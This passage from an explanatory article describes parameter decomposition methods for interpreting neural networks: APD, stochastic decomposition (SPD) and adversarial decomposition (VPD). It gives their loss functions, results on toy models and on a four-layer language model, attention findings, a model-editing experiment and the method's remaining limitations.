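APD is also impractical for larger networks. Each part takes as much memory as the whole network, so 1,000 parts take 1,000 times as much. Someone also has to choose k in advance, and the method finds the right parts only for a narrow range of settings. Slopes can also be misleading. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to the part responsible has almost no effect, even though removing that part could have a large one.

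### Removing parts by random amounts

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used fewer numbers to describe each part by giving it rank one, meaning it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A part of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns then takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. They later group parts that work together, since a mechanism may need several directions or layers.

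Their method, SPD, also doesn't need k. A small trained function gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays whole, while a part with g = 0 can end up at any strength. The loss is

mean(W − Σuvᵀ)² + β₁D(f(x), fₘ(x)) + β₂Σgᵖ

where uvᵀ is a rank-one part and fₘ(x) is the output after the random changes. (SPD also uses a version of the middle term that changes one layer at a time.) The last term pushes every importance towards zero, so a part should keep a high importance only if weakening it would change the output.

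Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be a simpler test, but like pruning, it can miss effects that cancel. If one part adds 4 to a token's score and another subtracts 4, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unnecessary. Shrinking each part by a random amount reveals the problem, because the two parts rarely shrink equally.

A decomposition could include a part for every training example that produces the right output by itself, plus one more part to make the total equal the original weights. This would not explain how the network works, but it would pass a test that switched on only the part for each example. Randomly leaving other parts on also rules out such a decomposition, because those parts spoil the output.

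SPD recovered the directions of the features in the pentagon model and the 40-feature model almost perfectly, and their lengths to within about 1%. It used five of the 20 parts available for the pentagon model. Bushnaq and colleagues then added a layer to the pentagon model that passes its two inputs on unchanged. A transcoder could describe even this simple layer with more and more specialised features. SPD used two parts for it, the correct number, whereas APD failed on the extended model.

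On the network with 100 functions, APD and SPD both split the MLP's input weights into one part per function, but they disagreed on the output weights. APD split these into 100 parts too, while SPD found 50 parts that were nearly always in use together, which amounts to one large block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think that APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They had not been sure of the right answer beforehand, so the result isn't clear evidence that SPD can recover a known mechanism. SPD also worked on a three-layer version that was too difficult for APD, but the strength of the importance penalty still had to be chosen carefully. When it was too weak, a single feature used many parts, and when it was too strong, the error rose.

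### Searching for the worst removal

Removing parts at random can still miss effects that cancel out when many parts are involved. Suppose 100 parts judged unimportant affect a score, half of them adding 1 and half subtracting 1. If we set each part to a random strength, their total effect is typically only about 3 in either direction. If we keep the parts that add and remove those that subtract, the total effect is 50.

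Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that parts trained only with random removal could fail this kind of test so badly that the network did worse than guessing. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the parts to withstand them. Its loss has five terms:

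β₁D(f, f_worst) + β₂D(f, f_random) + β₃Σs + β₄Σs log₂(1 + s) + β₅mean(Δ²)

Here s is the sum, over a batch of text, of a part's importance raised to the power p, and Δ is the original weights minus all the parts. VPD treats this remainder as unimportant and can remove it too.

The fourth term discourages parts that combine unrelated jobs. For example, one part might be fully important in eight places, four for each of two jobs. Splitting it into two parts would leave the third term at 8 but lower the sum in the fourth term from 25.4 to 18.6. Without the fourth term, some parts did one job when their input was positive and another when it was negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron.

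### Splitting a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 of its matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, and left out only those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. Of the 38,912 parts available, 9,972 remained in use, and on average 205 of these had some importance at each position in the text.

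The table shows how well the model predicted new text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the fraction of the original training the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Version | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
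| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the parts with any importance raised perplexity by about 26%. The 205 parts therefore account for most of what the model does at a given position, but leave out much of what it learned later in training. The researchers write that they could easily have improved these last two results by training for them directly, but this wouldn't have shown that the parts were more accurate.

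The parts in use contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, so the full description is about as long as the original 28 million weights. Explaining a single prediction takes fewer numbers, because the parts that matter at one position contain at most about 790,000 on average, less than 3% of the number of weights. Someone could read an eight-word label for every part in under five and a half hours, although the automatic labels sometimes missed what a part did.

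VPD didn't split the weights ever more finely when it had more parts available. Across an eightfold range, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the features they had. (Linsefors, who worked on the project, uses such part counts to argue against superposition in neurons.)

VPD also reproduced the MLP blocks better than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active units. This clear lead disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders to match the model's final output, but those transcoders did worse under conditions they weren't trained for. A language model rated VPD's more important parts about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features. That rating is open to the same doubt as the scores Heap and colleagues tested, so the results of removing parts are better evidence.

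### What the parts do

The clearest gain was in attention, which transcoders don't handle well. Most parts of the query and key matrices were spread over several heads. In the second layer, one query part and one key part were active on almost every token, and together they directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their combined effect destroyed this attention in those heads, so studying each head separately would have split one mechanism into several pieces.

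The researchers also traced individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. A search found six parts that could make this prediction on their own. Four carried information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two used the verb to predict a pronoun. These six parts gave "her" an even higher probability of 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser chose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to leave on. A search that allowed for such choices kept 150 parts, which held the probability at 0.443.

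The six parts are enough to produce "her", but not enough to suppress the parts that make other words more likely. One of the six also seemed to have unrelated uses, since it was active on both female names and scientific text.

An experiment with brackets is stronger evidence that the simpler search misleads, because it compares the result with the intact model. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a few parts of the second layer's attention output from the full model lowered this to 0.015. But when only the selected parts were switched on, removing those same few parts left the probability at almost 1. Without the search for harmful combinations, a reader would have concluded that they didn't matter. Drori's pruned circuits failed in a similar way.

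Parts can also be useful for editing a model. The researchers chose a task involving emoticons because a few parts seemed to deal only with them. They changed what one part writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples caused fewer side effects in nearby text but more elsewhere.

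### What still stands in the way

Removing some combinations of VPD's supposedly unimportant parts still changes the model's predictions a great deal. In a search for harmful removals, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 nats after 20 steps and by 25 nats after 160. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would differ from the original by at most 10.8 nats.

It isn't clear how strict the test should be. As with pruned circuits, an unrestricted search could make even a good decomposition fail by exploiting noise. Here the noise is the small effects of inactive mechanisms, which normally cancel out. When testing the parts, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore made the search use the same removals for every text in a batch, so that it couldn't exploit noise in a single text. They suggest that a decomposition should be robust enough for the removals people would actually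 want to make, but they have no general rule for how robust that is.

VPD also takes a lot of computation and tuning. To estimate which parts matter, it trains a second transformer. Judging by its stated dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. A reader can check its estimates by removing parts, but can't easily see how it computes them. Applying VPD to a new model usually requires adjusting six settings, three of which need extensive tuning. If the penalty on importance is too strong, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too weak, too many parts stay active.

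Even when the parts are good, the connections between them remain hard to read. All the parts communicate through the same residual stream, so a part can respond to signals meant for others, and later parts may cancel the effect. Because of superposition, the researchers expect these interactions to outnumber the ones that matter to the output. The 9,972 parts form almost 50 million pairs, more than the number of weights they came from. Turner, Wu and Batson called for better units after finding too many useful connections between features, and it has not yet been shown that VPD's parts have few enough.

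For now, Bushnaq and colleagues measure connections on one text at a time, using slopes, as in Anthropic's attribution graphs. Such a graph shows which parts influenced which others, but not by what rule, and nobody could calculate the output from it without the original model. Preliminary tests suggest that the parts of MLP blocks interact more simply than they might have. If further tests confirm this, researchers may be able to replace the slopes with rules that apply to every text.
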